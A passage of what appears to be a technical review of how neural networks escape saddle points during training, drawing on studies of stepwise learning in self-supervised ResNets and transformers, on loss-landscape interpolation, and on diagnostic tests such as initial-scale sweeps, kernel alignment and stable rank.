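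This prediction closely matched the behavior of a linear model with ten outputs, trained on 500 pairs of crops from CIFAR-10 with starting weights near 10⁻⁷. Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on STL-10 photographs with three established methods. They multiplied the standard starting weights by 0.093 for Barlow Twins, 0.087 for SimCLR and 0.133 for VICReg, and used smaller learning rates. With all three methods, the embeddings gained dimensions in distinct steps, and the hidden layer from which practitioners usually take features changed at the same moments. The smaller starting weights slowed training and lowered accuracy on a later classification task by a few percent.

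Simon and colleagues chose these scale factors to make the steps clear, so the runs with standard weights and learning rates are a harder test. In those runs, the strengths of the embedding directions still split into two groups, one that had grown and one that had not, and directions moved from the lower group to the upper one as training went on. With Barlow Twins and VICReg, a few directions sometimes moved together. SimCLR showed steps even in its loss curve. A fourth method, BYOL, did not show stepwise learning when the researchers first tried it.

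The theory was less successful at predicting which directions the ResNets would learn. The neural tangent kernel at the start of training gave poor predictions. Predictions from the kernel at the end of training overlapped with the learned directions by 52% to 62%, compared with 2.5% for random directions, but that kernel is available only after training. So there is good evidence for stepwise growth in these networks, but only partial support for the linear account of what they learn at each step.

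### Transformers and language models

In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues tested transformers at their default initial scale. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The main runs used Adam and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and text prediction.

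For each attention head in a transformer, researchers computed the product of the query and key weights and the product of the value and output weights. They subtracted each product's initial value and measured the stable rank of the difference, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. The stable rank rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. In a six-layer vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, starting with smaller weights made the final stable rank even lower. These results are consistent with earlier reports that trained transformer weights do not have low rank, because the trained weights still include the random starting weights.

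Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved, under extra assumptions, that a simplified transformer learns in stages. All its attention matrices are diagonal, and training changes only those matrices, so the output depends on products uᵢvᵢ of pairs of weights. This is the structure of a diagonal linear network, except that the rest of the model can be nonlinear. When the weights start at size α, each stage lasts a time proportional to log(1/α), and at most one new product grows per stage. In a toy task with a single diagonal head, stages were already visible at α = 0.01. The extra assumptions concern the points where training pauses, and the researchers checked them only in the toy task. The proof does not cover Adam or cross-entropy.

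The main experiments are hard to interpret because they use Adam. Atanasov and colleagues argue from their one-weight model that Adam, like sign descent, leaves the saddle almost immediately, so silent alignment should not occur. If so, slow exponential growth near zero cannot explain the gradual rise in rank under Adam. Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw a similar rise with SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the effect does not depend on Adam, but the two optimisers may produce it for different reasons.

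For attention, theory and experiment match most closely in much smaller models. Zhang and colleagues' theory of linear attention predicts how the data distribution and starting weights affect the length and number of the plateaus. These studies include no comparable predictions for GPT-2, and the GPT-2 runs used only one initial scale.

Language models seem to learn simple statistics of text first. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) found evidence that they learn the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) and of short token sequences early in training. The escape laws suggest a similar order. A trainable constant in the output can fit single-token frequencies without leaving a saddle. Predicting a token from the one before it takes a product of at least two weights, and longer contexts also require attention weights. But lazy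 training also fits the strongest patterns first, and token frequencies are very strong patterns, so this order is only weak evidence of an escape from a saddle.

### What ordinary training does differently

Standard initialisation keeps signals at roughly the same size from layer to layer, so the output does not start near zero. Very wide networks with this initialisation approach the lazy regime. Networks of practical width do learn features, but this alone does not show they started near the saddle. Bantzis and colleagues list several other ways to leave the lazy regime, including large learning rates, gradient noise, weight decay and long training with cross-entropy.

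Normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a fixed size, remove the saddle for the weights just before them. If we multiply those weights by 0.1, the normalised output stays the same and the gradient becomes ten times larger. One step of SGD then changes the weights a hundred times as much relative to their size. Small initial weights therefore make such a layer change direction faster, whereas the theory without normalisation predicts a delay. Weights with no normalisation directly after them can still start near a saddle.

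Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, have an even larger effect. A chain of ten scalar weights at ε = 0.01 would need about 10¹⁵ units of time to escape. With a skip connection around each weight, the chain becomes f(x) = (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)…(1 + w₁₀)x. When every w is zero, the output is x and the slope with respect to each weight is 1 − c. This is nonzero unless the network already fits the data, so the origin is not a saddle. ResNets and transformers place two or more weight matrices inside each skip connection. For a single block with two weights, f(x) = (1 + ab)x, the slopes at a = b = 0 are zero, but the escape time grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. Skip connections can therefore replace one very long plateau with many short ones.

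Large steps make the remaining plateaus harder to see. In the two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, gradient descent is stable at the solution only if ηs is below 1 for the strongest mode. Close to that limit, the mode's weights nearly double at every step and grow from 0.01 to 1 in about seven steps. A mode one hundredth as strong takes about 460 steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, the first escape would be too short to notice, and the second would take less than half a percent of the training.

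These arguments explain why ordinary runs rarely begin with a long plateau. They do not rule out stepwise learning later, since Simon and colleagues saw it at standard scale in ResNet-50, which has both skip connections and normalisation layers.

### Loss curves without visible plateaus

The best-known early challenge came from Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*. They computed the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones for seven kinds of model, including networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a recurrent language model. In most cases the loss fell smoothly. They found no evidence that saddles or local minima slowed SGD, and suggested that uneven curvature and gradient noise were the main difficulties. On MNIST, most of the learning happened in the first few passes through the data, before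 progress slowed.

Their plots did show signs of the saddle, though SGD escaped it easily. The loss was flat near the starting point and curved downwards early in training, and they reproduced both features with the two-weight network.

A plot of the loss along a line also cannot show how long an escape takes. For the two-weight network with c = 1, the loss at a fraction p of the way to the solution is about ½(1 − p²)², whether the weights start at 0.01 or at 0.000001. The plots look the same, but the escape takes three times as long from the smaller start. The line plots of Goodfellow and colleagues are therefore not evidence against the theory, although their paper is convincing on the narrower point that the first saddle takes up little time in well-tuned networks.

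The smooth descent along the line turned out to be specific to easy tasks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, the error along the line stayed at chance level until close to the trained weights, and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet it stayed there until the line reached the trained weights. SGD does not follow this line, so neither the flat stretch nor the smooth descent is evidence about whether training encounters a saddle.

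Smooth loss curves are also ambiguous because they can contain many overlapping drops, as in the theories of large linear and quadratic networks. This was seen in practice in self-supervised networks at standard scale, where the steps were easier to see in the embedding directions than in the loss. But a claim that every smooth curve is made up of small steps would fit any result. To support it, a researcher has to find the individual directions and show that they grow at different times.

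### How to test a run for an escape

The most direct test is to train the same network with SGD from several initial scales and record when the loss first falls by a fixed amount. If two layers start small, each halving of their initial weights should add the same extra time. With three small layers, each halving should double the delay, and with four it should quadruple it. Time here is the sum of the step sizes so far, because many runs begin with a warm-up of tiny steps that produces a flat loss curve by itself. In networks with normalisation layers, it is better to divide the output by γ, as Atanasov and colleagues did, than to shrink the weights, since shrinking a normalised layer may not bring the network any closer to a saddle.

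Alignment provides a separate check. For a network whose first phase is nearly linear, we can compute the leading singular vectors of C before training and track how much of the weights lies along them. The overlap should rise while the loss is still flat. In a deep ReLU network or a transformer, C may not give the right direction, so Atanasov and colleagues measured how well the similarities between hidden activations match the labels. With K as the matrix of similarities and y as the list of labels, this alignment is

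yᵀKy / (‖K‖·|y|²).

The result depends on how we measure the size ‖K‖. Suppose K starts with ten eigenvalues of 1, one of them along y. Later the one along y grows to 4, another grows to 5, and the rest stay at 1. If ‖K‖ is the sum of the eigenvalues, alignment rises from 0.10 to 0.24. If it is the largest eigenvalue, alignment falls from 1 to 0.8. Atanasov and colleagues saw the measures disagree in this way in practice and got the clearest results with the sum. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before looking at the run. When alignment rises early, this also shows that a network can build useful features while its loss is flat, so using the loss drop to date those features gives too late a time.

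The rank of the weight change is the easiest quantity to measure, but it is the weakest evidence on its own. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 2, so a low stable rank does not rule out many smaller directions. Low rank can also arise without any saddle. If a two-layer linear network with ten outputs trains in the lazy regime, W₂ hardly moves, and the change in W₁ is W₂ᵀ times a matrix with ten rows. The rank of this change is at most ten, however many hidden units there are.

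Following the individual singular values of the change is more informative. After an escape from small weights under SGD, they should rise one after another, and the gaps between them should widen when the run starts from a smaller scale. A second run with γ well below 1 gives a lazy network for comparison. Its alignment should stay nearly constant, and any low rank that appears there can be explained without a saddle.
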